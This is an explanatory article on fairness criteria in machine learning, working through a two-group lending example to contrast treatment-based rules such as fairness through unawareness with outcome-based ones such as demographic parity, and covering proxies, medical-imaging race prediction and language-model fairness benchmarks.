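# Treatment-based and outcome-based fairness criteria in machine learning

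## Two kinds of fairness rule: how people are treated and how decisions turn out

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat people fairly. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, employers to sort job applicants, and courts to decide whom to release before trial. A model learns from past cases to estimate something unknown, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan, and a person or a program then acts on the estimate. A fairness criterion is a precise condition on such a system, usually meant to rule out discrimination by race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. The concern predates machine learning. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the 1960s, when psychometricians began to study the fairness of educational tests as predictors of performance at school or work.

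Most fairness criteria are either treatment-based or outcome-based. A treatment-based criterion restricts what information a decision rule may use or which people it must treat alike. An outcome-based criterion restricts the statistics of the decisions across groups, for instance by requiring that equal shares of men and women get a loan. United States discrimination law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means an unjustified unequal effect of a practice that is neutral on its face. Most people would endorse both ideas without noticing any tension between them, but a small lending example shows how it arises.

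### Notation and a lending example

A is the protected attribute, the characteristic that is not supposed to affect the decision. X is everything else the decision-maker knows about a person, and Y is the true outcome that the model is meant to predict. In lending, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would default. The model uses X, or X and A together, to compute a score S, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. A rule then turns the score into a decision D, with D = 1 for approval and D = 0 for refusal. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues for separating the score from the decision, because a decision changes a person's situation, and fairness or unfairness comes from how the decision-maker uses the prediction.

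Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that the lender's model sorts them into three score bands.

| Score band | Chance of repaying | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: would repay | Group 2: applicants | Group 2: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 600 | 480 | 200 | 160 |
| Medium | 50% | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Low | 20% | 200 | 40 | 600 | 120 |
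| All | | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 | 380 |

Within a band, people in both groups are equally likely to repay, so once an applicant's band is known, their group adds no information about repayment. The groups differ only in how many people fall into each band. This gives them very different base rates, where a base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In group 1, 62% would repay, compared with 38% in group 2.

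The example takes these figures as true, but a real lender could not. Mitchell and colleagues note that some records of past repayment cover only loans from formal banking institutions, so they may understate how reliably people repaid in immigrant communities that relied more on informal lending.

If the lender approves every High applicant and refuses everyone else, people with the same score get the same decision, whatever their group. Mitchell and colleagues call this "single-threshold fairness". If the model computes the score from X alone, the rule is also group-blind, meaning it does not take A as an input.

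A lender with no interest in fairness would arrive at the same rule. If a repaid loan earns g and a default loses l, a loan is worth making when S × g > (1 − S) × l, or equivalently when S > l / (g + l). This cut-off doesn't depend on the applicant's group. If a default loses twice what a repaid loan earns, the cut-off is two-thirds, and only High applicants clear it. A lender with money for exactly 800 loans would choose the same applicants, because the 800 High applicants are the most likely to repay.

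The argument depends on conditions that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The score must be close to the true probability. The lender must also be willing to evaluate each case separately and give every case equal weight, so that refusing one person a loan for an education counts the same as refusing another a similar loan for a vacation home.

### The rates

Five rates describe what the one-cut-off rule does. The definitions of true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value follow *Classification*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning.

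| Rate | Definition | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of all applicants, the share who would repay | 62% | 38% |
| Selection rate | Of all applicants, the share the lender approves | 60% | 20% |
| True positive rate | Of those who would repay, the share the lender approves | 480 of 620, or 77.4% | 160 of 380, or 42.1% |
| False positive rate | Of those who would default, the share the lender approves | 120 of 380, or 31.6% | 40 of 620, or 6.5% |
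| Positive predictive value | Of those the lender approves, the share who would repay | 480 of 600, or 80% | 160 of 200, or 80% |

In all, borrowers repay 640 of the 800 loans. The lender has been even-handed by some measures but not others. Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in either group, and overall accuracy is the same, because the lender makes the right decision on 740 of the 1,000 applicants in each group. But group 1 gets three times as many loans, and among applicants who would repay, those in group 2 are little more than half as likely to be approved as those in group 1.

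Which of these figures matters most depends partly on whether one is being evaluated or making the decision. The true and false positive rates are each calculated among people who are alike in whether they would repay, and Mitchell and colleagues associate these rates with the point of view of the people being evaluated. Positive predictive value is calculated among people who received the same decision, so it fits the point of view of the lender, who knows the score when deciding but cannot know who will default.

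Calibration within groups is a property of the score alone. It holds if, in every group, a fraction s of the people with score s have the outcome. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every s and a. The three bands, with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, satisfy this by construction.

Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal positive predictive value. If the lender lowers the cut-off to approve Medium applicants too, the scores remain exactly as calibrated as before. But the lender now makes 800 loans in group 1, of which borrowers repay 580, or 72.5%, and 400 loans in group 2, of which borrowers repay 260, or 65%. The positive predictive values were equal under the stricter cut-off only because every approved applicant came from a single band.

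### Can one check the criterion without data?

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, sort the best-known fairness criteria by whether their definitions refer to outcomes. Their practical test is whether evaluating a criterion requires an actual dataset, which is true only of criteria defined by outcomes.

Their examples of criteria that don't refer to outcomes are fairness through unawareness, under which the rule may not use the protected attribute A; individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people; and randomisation, which replaces judgement with a lottery. Their outcome-based examples are demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups; equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates; equality of odds, which also requires equal false positive rates; and equal calibration.

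An auditor who has only the lender's written policy, "approve High, refuse the rest", can confirm that equal scores lead to equal decisions. With the model's code, the auditor can also check whether the score takes A as an input. But the auditor can't work out the selection rates of 60% and 20% from the policy and code alone, because they depend on who applies. If each group had contained 400 High applicants, the same policy would have produced equal selection rates.

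The test concerns what someone needs to verify a criterion, and a criterion that passes it can still have large, predictable effects. A lottery is one example, and Card and Smith mention the United States Diversity Visa Lottery as a real case. If the lender drew 800 names at random from the 2,000 applicants, everyone would have a 40% chance, and the expected selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate would all be 40% in both groups. No applicant could complain of different treatment. But the lender would expect 400 repaid loans instead of 640, and positive predictive value would fall to the base rates of 62% in group 1 and 38% in group 2.

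Outcome-based criteria also differ in the data they need. To compare selection rates, an auditor needs only the list of decisions. Positive predictive value also requires repayment records, which the lender will have for everyone it approved. The true positive rate is harder to calculate because it depends on what refused applicants would have done, which nobody observes. The figure of 77.4% for group 1, for example, requires knowing that 140 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this gap as the problem of selective labels. Card and Smith conclude that one can properly verify a criterion that depends on these outcomes only with data that reveal the true outcome for everyone, for example because loans were assigned at random.

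The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle which family of rules to prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows that the maxim can support rival statistical measures, depending on how people have to be alike. In the lending example, the one-cut-off rule gives the same decision to applicants who are alike in their score. But applicants who are alike in that they would repay have chances of approval that differ by 35 percentage points between the groups.

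### Deontology and a narrow consequentialism

Card and Smith connect the two families to a much older division in ethics. Consequentialism is, roughly, the view that whether an action is right depends only on its results. Under deontological theories, some acts are forbidden or obligatory whatever their results.

A consequentialist looks for the policy with the best expected consequences among all those a lender could adopt. A deontologist first rules out some policies, however large their benefits. Criteria such as unawareness do the same, excluding every policy that uses A without considering its consequences. Card and Smith therefore see "more of a deontological flavor" in these criteria. They allow that somebody may have proposed such a criterion in the hope of good results, but the criterion itself does not test for those results.

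Outcome-based criteria look more like consequentialism, because we evaluate them by what happened. Card and Smith conclude that they are a severely restricted form of it. The criteria cover only the people the lender makes decisions about, and leave out their families, their neighbours and the bank's staff. They also cover only the immediate result of each decision, which gives the future zero weight. And each criterion assumes that a single function of predictions and outcomes, such as the gap in selection rates, is the only value that counts.

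Even the label "restricted consequentialism" may overstate how consequentialist parity criteria are. A consequentialist ranks states of affairs from better to worse, whereas a parity criterion in its strict form only sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable. A lender who refuses all 2,000 applicants approves 0% of each group and so satisfies demographic parity, but nobody who cared about results would count that as a success. In practice, people always combine the criterion with another aim, such as making loans that borrowers repay, and they rank outcomes mostly by that aim.

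### Rights as limits and rights as goals

A distinction drawn by the philosopher Robert Nozick helps explain what is special about treatment-based criteria. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he contrasts two ways a moral theory can take rights seriously. It can make respect for rights part of the goal, so that people should act to minimise the total amount of rights violation in society, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Or it can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations.

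The two give opposite answers in hard cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example of a murderer who can be stopped from killing three people only by killing a fourth, innocent person. Minimising violations favours killing the fourth person, because one violation is fewer than three. A side constraint forbids it, because the constraint governs what each agent does to each person, and the murderer is the one who would wrong the other three.

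Suppose that by denying ten applicants loans because of their group membership, a lender could stop a competitor from denying a hundred for the same reason. If the principle that no applicant should lose a loan because of group membership is a goal, the lender should deny the ten, but if it is a side constraint, the lender must not.

Fairness through unawareness is a side constraint: it prohibits a way of deciding about a person, even when deciding that way would improve the overall outcome. Nozick justifies side constraints on the ground that people lead separate lives, so a benefit to others does not compensate the person harmed to produce it. On this reasoning, each person treated in the prohibited way has an individual complaint. A breach of demographic parity, by contrast, is a fact about groups. If the selection rates for two groups totaling two thousand people are 60% and 20%, there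 are many ways to equalize them, so the rates alone do not show which rejected applicants would have been approved under parity.

The parallel is only formal. Nozick was defending rights against killing, assault and other aggression, and one can accept side constraints against these without extending the same protection to a credit model's inputs. How strict a side constraint must be is also open to dispute. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick himself leaves open whether a constraint may be violated to avert a catastrophe.

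### Constraint or objective is a separate question

The distinction between treatment-based and outcome-based criteria is different from the distinction between constraints and objectives. The field's vocabulary makes them easy to confuse, because engineers call any condition they impose on an optimiser a "constraint". Similar confusion has done damage before. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the bitter argument over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, to a lack of clarity about how people were assessing fairness.

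An engineer can impose demographic parity as a hard constraint by maximising the expected number of repaid loans subject to equal selection rates. Alternatively, the engineer can include it in the objective by maximising the expected number of repaid loans minus λ times the gap in selection rates, where λ is the penalty per percentage point of gap. Both versions are outcome-based because they restrict statistics across groups.

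In the lending example, we can calculate exactly how they relate. If we hold the number of loans at 800, start from the one-cut-off rule with its gap of 40 points, and move one loan from a High applicant in group 1 to a Medium applicant in group 2, expected repayments fall by 0.3, because the loan's chance of being repaid drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The gap narrows by 0.2 points, because one selection rate falls by 0.1 points and the other rises by 0.1. The swap improves the objective when λ is above 1.5 repaid loans per point. The optimiser therefore keeps the one-cut-off rule when λ is 1, but when λ is 2 it swaps loans until the selection rates are equal, as the hard constraint would require.

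In a footnote, Nozick considers turning a side constraint into a goal by giving one's own violations infinite negative weight. He dismisses such devices as "gimmicky" and points readers to mathematical methods that replace a constrained minimisation with a sequence of unconstrained ones. So we can tell little about a criterion's moral character from whether an engineer wrote it as a constraint or a penalty.

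Treatment-based criteria can also take either form. A designer may forbid a model to give similar people different scores, or may penalize it for each such difference. A criterion is treatment-based if it concerns how the decision rule handles a person or a pair of people. Demographic parity is a condition on group totals, however strictly it is enforced. In the swaps above, it causes High applicants in one group to be refused loans while Medium applicants in the other group get them.

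### What "outcome" covers

The word "outcome" causes a second confusion because it has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean the true outcome Y, which for a loan is repayment or default. In the phrase "outcome-based criterion", it refers to the pattern of decisions, sometimes in combination with Y. In ordinary speech, the outcome of a loan is what happens to the borrower, such as a business that grows or a debt that the family cannot pay. Criteria such as demographic parity and equalized odds do not measure outcomes in that last sense.

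The difference matters when approval is not clearly a benefit. Suppose a lender raises group 2's selection rate from 20% to 40% by approving its 200 Medium applicants. The gap between the groups shrinks, which is an improvement under demographic parity, but the lender has also made 100 loans that the borrowers will not repay. Mitchell and colleagues note that lending to someone who cannot repay could hurt that person's credit score, though they add that ability to repay may depend strongly on the terms of the loan. A lower interest rate or a longer term might turn some of those defaults into repayments. Neither a choice between approval and refusal at fixed terms nor the selection rate accounts for that possibility.

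Card and Smith make the same point about long-term effects. Easier credit can transform the life of a borrower or a community through education or a new business, but it can also lead to speculative borrowing and ruin. They cite the aftermath of the subprime mortgage crisis as an example of the harm lending policies can do when they ignore systemic effects. They conclude that a criterion based on a few short-term statistics guarantees nothing beyond those statistics. To find out whether the 100 Medium applicants in group 2 who default are worse off than if the lender had refused them, someone would have to follow them for years after the loan.

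## Fairness through unawareness: leaving the protected attribute out

Fairness through unawareness is the simplest treatment-based criterion. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as an algorithm not explicitly using any protected attribute A to make decisions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls the same idea "anti-classification" and requires decisions d to satisfy d(x, a) = d(x, a′) for every set of permitted features x and every pair of groups a and a′. Two applicants with the same permitted features therefore get the same decision, whatever their groups.

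The two versions are nearly equivalent. If A is not an input, the rule cannot give different decisions to people with the same X. But a program that takes A as an input and gives it a weight of zero technically violates the first version while satisfying the second. The condition applies to every step from data to decision. A lender who computes scores from X alone but sets a cut-off of 0.7 for one group and 0.5 for the other violates it. So does a lender who applies a single cut-off to scores computed from X and A, even though people with equal scores get the same decision.

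### What the criterion secures and how to check it

Unawareness guarantees each applicant that the lender would have made the same decision if their file had named the other group and nothing else in it had changed. This guarantee does not depend on who else applies.

Unawareness guarantees only that the decision stays the same when the protected attribute A changes and all other features are held fixed. But someone who had belonged to another group might well have had a different neighbourhood, school or job. Kusner and colleagues propose a more demanding criterion, counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same when A changes and everything that A causes changes with it.

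An auditor can read the list of inputs, or submit the same file twice with different values of A and compare the results. Neither check requires knowing the group of any real applicant. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, think this convenience is partly why blindness became the dominant idea of fairness in tests of language models. A tester only has to swap the name of the group and see whether the output changes. They add that blindness lets people ignore social context, including any history that might justify treating groups differently.

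The criterion also has a moral appeal, similar to that of anonymous marking at universities. An examiner who doesn't know whose script it is cannot favour or punish anyone for who they are. Fairness through unawareness is easy to state, and an applicant can understand it without any statistics.

### The argument and its premises

The moral argument for unawareness is that a decision wrongs someone on grounds of race or sex only if race or sex was a reason for it, and an attribute cannot be a reason for a rule's decision if the rule does not take it as an input. On this argument, a group-blind rule cannot wrong anyone on those grounds.

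The claim about inputs conflates the rule with the people who chose it. Suppose a manager at the bank wants few customers from group 2. If the bank approves only High applicants, group 2 gets 200 of 800 loans, or 25%. If it approves Medium applicants too, group 2 gets 400 of 1,200, or 33%. The manager can choose the stricter cut-off for that reason, and the rule will still pass both of the auditor's checks. A designer can select features with the same motive. Even if nobody has such a motive, an optimised model may recover A from the remaining features.

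The claim that a wrong requires A to be a reason is harder to assess. Economists distinguish statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses a protected attribute to pursue an unprejudiced goal such as profit, from taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Gary Becker, who introduced taste-based discrimination in 1957, did not make it depend on intent. His definition also covers an employer who turns away good workers out of ignorance of their productivity, and such an employer need not hold the workers' group against them. A defender of unawareness can reply that this employer is careless and does not discriminate. This preserves the premise but narrows the conclusion, because a group-blind rule may then still treat people badly in ways that follow from their group.

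Even if both premises are true, they show only that blind rules avoid one kind of wrong. A ban on A also requires showing that rules which use A commit that wrong. Card and Smith mention a standard objection to deontological theories, that such theories cannot justify the particular constraints they impose, and it has some force here. Using any input to a statistical model means judging an individual by the average of a group, so this does not distinguish A from the other inputs. The lender, for example, refuses a Medium applicant who would repay because half of the people with similar files would not. The history of race and sex as grounds for subordination does distinguish A, but it gives no reason to object when a lender uses A to benefit the group that suffered.

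I suspect the best defence of a complete ban is distrust.

One defence of banning the use of the protected attribute A is that decision-makers allowed to use it for good purposes may also use it for bad ones, and outsiders will struggle to tell which is happening. The ban is then a precaution, so it matters how much is lost by leaving A out.

### When the same features mean different things

In the lending example, ignoring group membership doesn't make predictions less accurate, because applicants in the same score band are equally likely to repay whatever their group. Suppose instead that repayment rates in the Medium band differ between the groups. Perhaps people in group 2 borrowed mostly from informal lenders, so a thin formal credit record is a weaker sign of risk for them.

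| Medium band | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Chance of repaying | 30% | 70% | 50% |

A model that uses X alone gives all 400 applicants in the Medium band a score of 0.5. The score is right on average, but it is 0.2 too high for group 1 and 0.2 too low for group 2, so it is no longer calibrated within groups. With the cut-off at two-thirds, the lender refuses them all. A model that also used A would give group 2's Medium applicants a score of 0.7, and the lender would approve them. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses two, using A would raise the lender's profit from 320 units to 340. It would also narrow the gap in selection rates, because group 2's rate would double to 40% while group 1's stayed at 60%.

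The general formula shows who bears most of the error. The best blind score for people with features x is

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σₐ P(A = a | X = x) × P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

The blind score is an average of the groups' true chances, weighted by how common each group is among people with those features. If 900 people from group 1 and 100 from group 2 shared the Medium features, the blind score would be 0.34, which is 4 points too high for group 1 and 36 points too low for group 2. A small group's score can therefore mostly reflect the chances of people outside the group.

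Corbett-Davies and Goel's main example comes from criminal justice. When a man and a woman have comparable criminal records, the woman is usually less likely to commit a violent crime later, so a score that ignores sex can systematically overstate women's risk and encourage judges to be too harsh on them. Because a gender-neutral score with one cut-off treats people with the same history alike, a judge using it might detain a woman and release a man who is equally dangerous. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, responded by adopting separate risk tools for women and men.

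Kusner and colleagues give a case in which leaving out the protected attribute creates a disparity where none existed. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. An insurer that sets prices by predicting accidents from car colour alone therefore overcharges members of that race.

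A numerical example shows how adding A removes the error. Let A be 1 for members of that race, who make up half of all drivers, and 0 for everyone else. Let aggressiveness U have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, let accident risk equal U, and let the preference for red be X = A + U. A regression on X and A recovers U exactly, as X − A. A regression on X alone has a slope of Cov(X, U) / Var(X) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and it predicts an average risk of 0.4 for the first group and −0.4 for the second, although the true average is 0 in both.

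Uneven records can have a similar effect in medicine. Wang and colleagues cite Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), who argue that race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality. If clinics record a risk factor less completely for one group, a blank in the record is weaker evidence of good health for that group, and a race-blind formula cannot adjust for this.

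Using A does not necessarily help the group that is worse off. If the figures in the table were reversed, so that Medium applicants repaid 70% of the time in group 1 and 30% in group 2, the model that uses A would send the 200 extra loans to group 1, and the gap in selection rates would grow from 40 points to 60. The added accuracy helps whichever group's repayment the blind score underestimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate statistical discrimination with a car insurer who charges men more because men have more accidents. A careful male driver then pays more because of other men's accidents, which is the kind of treatment that unawareness is meant to prevent.

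Corbett-Davies and Goel would generally accept using the protected attribute A. They favour estimating risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same cut-off to everyone, though they allow that this policy does not suit every situation. Someone who thinks that judging people by race or sex is worse than misjudging them by other features can accept all of the arithmetic and still object to using A.

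### Not using the attribute and not recording it

A lender that never records A could not discover the problem in the table. Even if it lent to all 400 Medium applicants, it would find that 200 repaid, as the score of 0.5 predicted, and would not see the split between 30% and 70%. It also could not calculate selection rates or error rates by group, so it could not test any outcome-based criterion.

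Unawareness restricts only what the rule uses when it decides, so a lender can still collect A on a separate form, keep it from the model and the loan officers, and give it only to an auditor. Applicants then have to trust the lender to keep A separate, and if many leave the form blank, the rates the auditor measures may be misleading. Engineers can also use A during training and still produce a group-blind rule.

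### Language models and questions where equal treatment is the error

Developers cannot delete a column to hide the protected attribute from a language model, because the attribute is in the text as a name, a pronoun or a plain statement. Only the second version of unawareness applies, which requires the answer to stay the same whichever group the text refers to. Language models also handle a much wider range of questions than a lender does, and the correct answers to some of them differ by group. For example, the United States military draft has applied to men and not to women.

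Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rested on the assumption that a fair model ignores group differences. They then built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them the same. The four descriptive benchmarks cover facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The four normative ones involve a value judgement, for instance that it is more harmful to assume a Muslim is a terrorist than to assume an atheist is.

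They score each model in two ways. Difference awareness is the model's accuracy at picking the right group on the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction. Contextual awareness is c / (c + w), where c is the number of those questions the model answers correctly and w is the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly singles out a group. A model that always drew a distinction, and picked the right group whenever a distinction was called for, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

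In late 2024 they tested ten models from five families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but capability did not correlate with difference awareness. They also tried four prompts that other researchers had proposed to reduce bias, such as an instruction to avoid stereotypes. These lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, sometimes on matters of fact. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after such a prompt, that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

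These scores need some caution because they depend on value judgments and on the wording of prompts. People who reject affirmative action will reject some of the normative answers, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they accept. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that the model Phi-4's difference awareness on the asylum questions ranged from 0.458 to 0.753 across 22 combinations of prompts.

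Later work found that models can also over-report group differences. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to classify whether a question required recognising a group difference, without answering the question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct classified 88.6% of prompts as requiring it, when only 50.2% did, and was right on just 11.3% of the equal-treatment cases. Further training raised its overall accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Accuracy on cases where groups do differ barely changed, from 65.9% to 65.2%, so the whole gain came from equal-treatment cases. Part of the gain came from the model giving usable answers, since more than a quarter of its original outputs had been unclassifiable refusals or evasions.

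Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier answer. They had ten models decide whether group membership mattered before answering. Of the five methods they compared, this two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

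The account fits some of GPT-5.6-Luna's results well. On questions about harmful assumptions, the model's difference awareness rose from 17.2% to 41.9%, and its overall accuracy rose from 57.1% to 68.9%. On questions about affirmative action, however, difference awareness rose from 76.8% to 89.7% while overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%, which implies that accuracy on the equal-treatment half dropped from about 44% to 14%. In the first step, the model had judged that group membership mattered in 96.7% of these questions, but it mattered in only half. Overall accuracy reached 85.9% when the researchers supplied the correct judgement, so the model's main difficulty on these questions was telling which occupations called for a distinction.

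A habit of falling back on equal treatment can hardly explain the mistakes of some smaller models. On the harmful-assumption questions, the published scores imply that Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B never gave the equal-treatment answer where it was correct when they answered in one step.

Training can also make models less blind to protected attributes where blindness is appropriate. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They took a small model that they had fine-tuned on text without references to people, and trained it with reinforcement learning on only the pairs where race and gender were irrelevant. A second model, the reward model, scored the answers for quality.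 The answers became more helpful, but they also came to depend more on the group named in the prompt.

The bias grows partly because the standard training method ranks several answers to the same prompt against each other and never compares answers across the two prompts in a pair. If the reward model scores a warm tone higher when the prompt mentions a woman and a direct list higher when it mentions a man, the trained model learns to answer them differently. Demir and colleagues' most successful remedy takes the answers written for both groups, swaps the demographic words where necessary, scores them under the same prompt, and penalises any gap in average score. This slowed the growth of the bias without preventing it. Someone must also decide beforehand on which prompts the model should ignore the demographic group. Demir and colleagues plan to release their prompt pairs but not the division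 into categories, because they do not want to present their own judgements as ground truth.

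## Proxies: how an optimised model recovers what was removed

A lender that deletes the protected attribute A from its data usually keeps much of the information A contained. Neighbourhood, school, occupation and first language are distributed differently across groups, so together they can reveal an applicant's group fairly accurately. Researchers call this redundant encoding, because the data contains the same information more than once. A proxy is a permitted feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about A.

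Training makes use of redundant encoding because it adjusts a model until its scores match recorded labels as closely as possible. If people in different groups have different labels even when their other features are the same, knowing the group would reduce the model's errors, and so would any feature that partly reveals the group. The optimiser therefore puts weight on such features for the same reason it puts weight on income. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each feature may look harmless.

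The earlier formula for the best blind repayment score applies to any label. If X carries no information about A, the formula's weights, P(A = a | X = x), are the same for everyone. If X determines A, the weights are 0 and 1, and the blind model gives each applicant the same score as a model with access to A would.

### A neighbourhood with no bearing on repayment

Suppose the lender trains its model on its managers' past decisions. The managers approved every High applicant in group 1, half of the High applicants in group 2, and nobody else. 90% of group 1 live in the North of the city, and 90% of group 2 live in the South. Neighbourhood does not affect repayment, so 80% of High applicants would repay in both places. The model's inputs are the score band and the neighbourhood, but not the group.

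| High applicants | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 540 | 60 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 180 |
| Past approvals | 550 of 560 | 150 of 240 |
| Blind model's score | 98.2% | 62.5% |

Because most High applicants in the South belong to group 2, the managers' treatment of group 2 lowers the score of everyone there. High applicants' scores average 94.6% in group 1 and 66.1% in group 2. The gap is 28.6 points, so 57% of the managers' 50-point gap remains after A is removed.

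That percentage measures how much neighbourhood reveals. Code A as 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. If the labels differ between the groups by the same amount whatever the permitted features, the share of the gap that the best blind model keeps is

Var(P(A = 1 | X)) / Var(A),

the fraction of the variation in group membership that the permitted features explain. Among High applicants this is 0.107 / 0.1875, or 57%. The gain in accuracy follows the same proportion. A model that gave every High applicant the overall approval rate of 87.5% would have a mean squared error of 0.109. Access to A would cut this to 0.063, and access to neighbourhood cuts it to 0.083, which is 57% of the way.

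The blind model keeps more of the gap as proxies are added. Suppose the file also records which of two phone companies an applicant uses, and that this is as informative about group as neighbourhood is, but unrelated to neighbourhood within each group. The blind model then keeps 77% of the gap, and a third such feature raises this to 88%.

A cut-off can make the result worse than the managers' own decisions. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 70%, it approves High applicants in the North and refuses those in the South. It then approves 90% of group 1's High applicants and 10% of group 2's, a gap of 80 points. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender would approve all 800, with no gap. The 70% cut-off also refuses 60 High applicants in group 1 whom the managers would have approved, because the model scores them low on account of their neighbours.

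Training the model on repayment instead removes the problem here. The model would score High applicants at 80% in both neighbourhoods, and so give neighbourhood no weight, provided the managers ignored risk when choosing which half of group 2's High applicants to approve.

### Why the proxy predicts the label

In this example neighbourhood matters only because the labels are biased. In other cases a proxy may help predict the true outcome. If jobs in the South were less secure, people there would default more often regardless of their group, and a lender that ignored neighbourhood would misjudge both groups. Better use of such features can still widen disparities. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, cite a finding by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) that machine-learning models in credit markets can predict more accurately while increasing disparities between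 racial groups, because the gains from better prediction are spread unevenly.

A proxy can also improve accuracy purely by standing in for the group. In the earlier variant of the example, Medium applicants repaid 30% of the time in group 1 and 70% in group 2, and a model using the band alone scored them all at 50%. Adding neighbourhood would give scores of 34% in the North and 66% in the South. This would recover 64% of the real difference between the groups, and most of group 2's Medium applicants would get scores closer to their true chances. Someone who objects to any use of group membership should object to this correction too, since the model is making the same inference as before.

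Finally, someone may use a proxy to disguise deliberate discrimination. A manager who wants few customers from group 2 could refuse applicants from the South without mentioning groups. Intent matters legally, but the manager's decisions can be identical to those of an optimised model that nobody designed to discriminate. Designers can also use proxies to raise a disadvantaged group's selection rate.

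The lender cannot distinguish these cases using the training data alone. Adding neighbourhood reduces error if it helps to predict the label, whether the label records risk or prejudice. The lender also needs to know how people produced the labels, and usually needs A as well.

### How much the remaining data reveal

Image models can predict a patient's race from medical scans, although radiologists generally believe that they cannot do so themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On data from hospitals outside the training set, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.87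 to 0.96 on chest CT scans. On mammograms, the AUC was 0.81.

The team then looked for the feature responsible. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. After the team removed bone-density information from chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole, so the signal was not confined to one region. Even images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels gave results above chance.

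These models were trained to predict race, so they show only that the information is available. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, comes closer to showing redundant encoding in use. The researchers trained one model to detect disease and another to recognise the same patient in different X-rays. They then froze each model's internal features and trained only a new final layer to predict race from them. The AUC was 0.86 for the disease model and 0.83 for the patient-matching model. Both models had kept a good deal of information about race despite being trained for other purposes, but this does not establish that the disease model's diagnoses depended on it.

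The finding does not hold equally for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart but predicted race less well, and that the race predictions transferred poorly between institutions. Its experiments suggest that the models inferred race from known differences between patient populations. A model under a blind rule can still use such differences, including body build and disease, as proxies for race.

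Written applications also reveal information about applicants beyond what is in the labelled fields. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) made 620 versions of 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney. The versions differed only in a closing section on activities, interests and community work, and all of them listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight language models had to choose the applicant's background from five options or answer that they could not tell. On average, they identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cue was explicit, but when it was faint, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. A test with only obvious cues would therefore have missed most of the difference between models.

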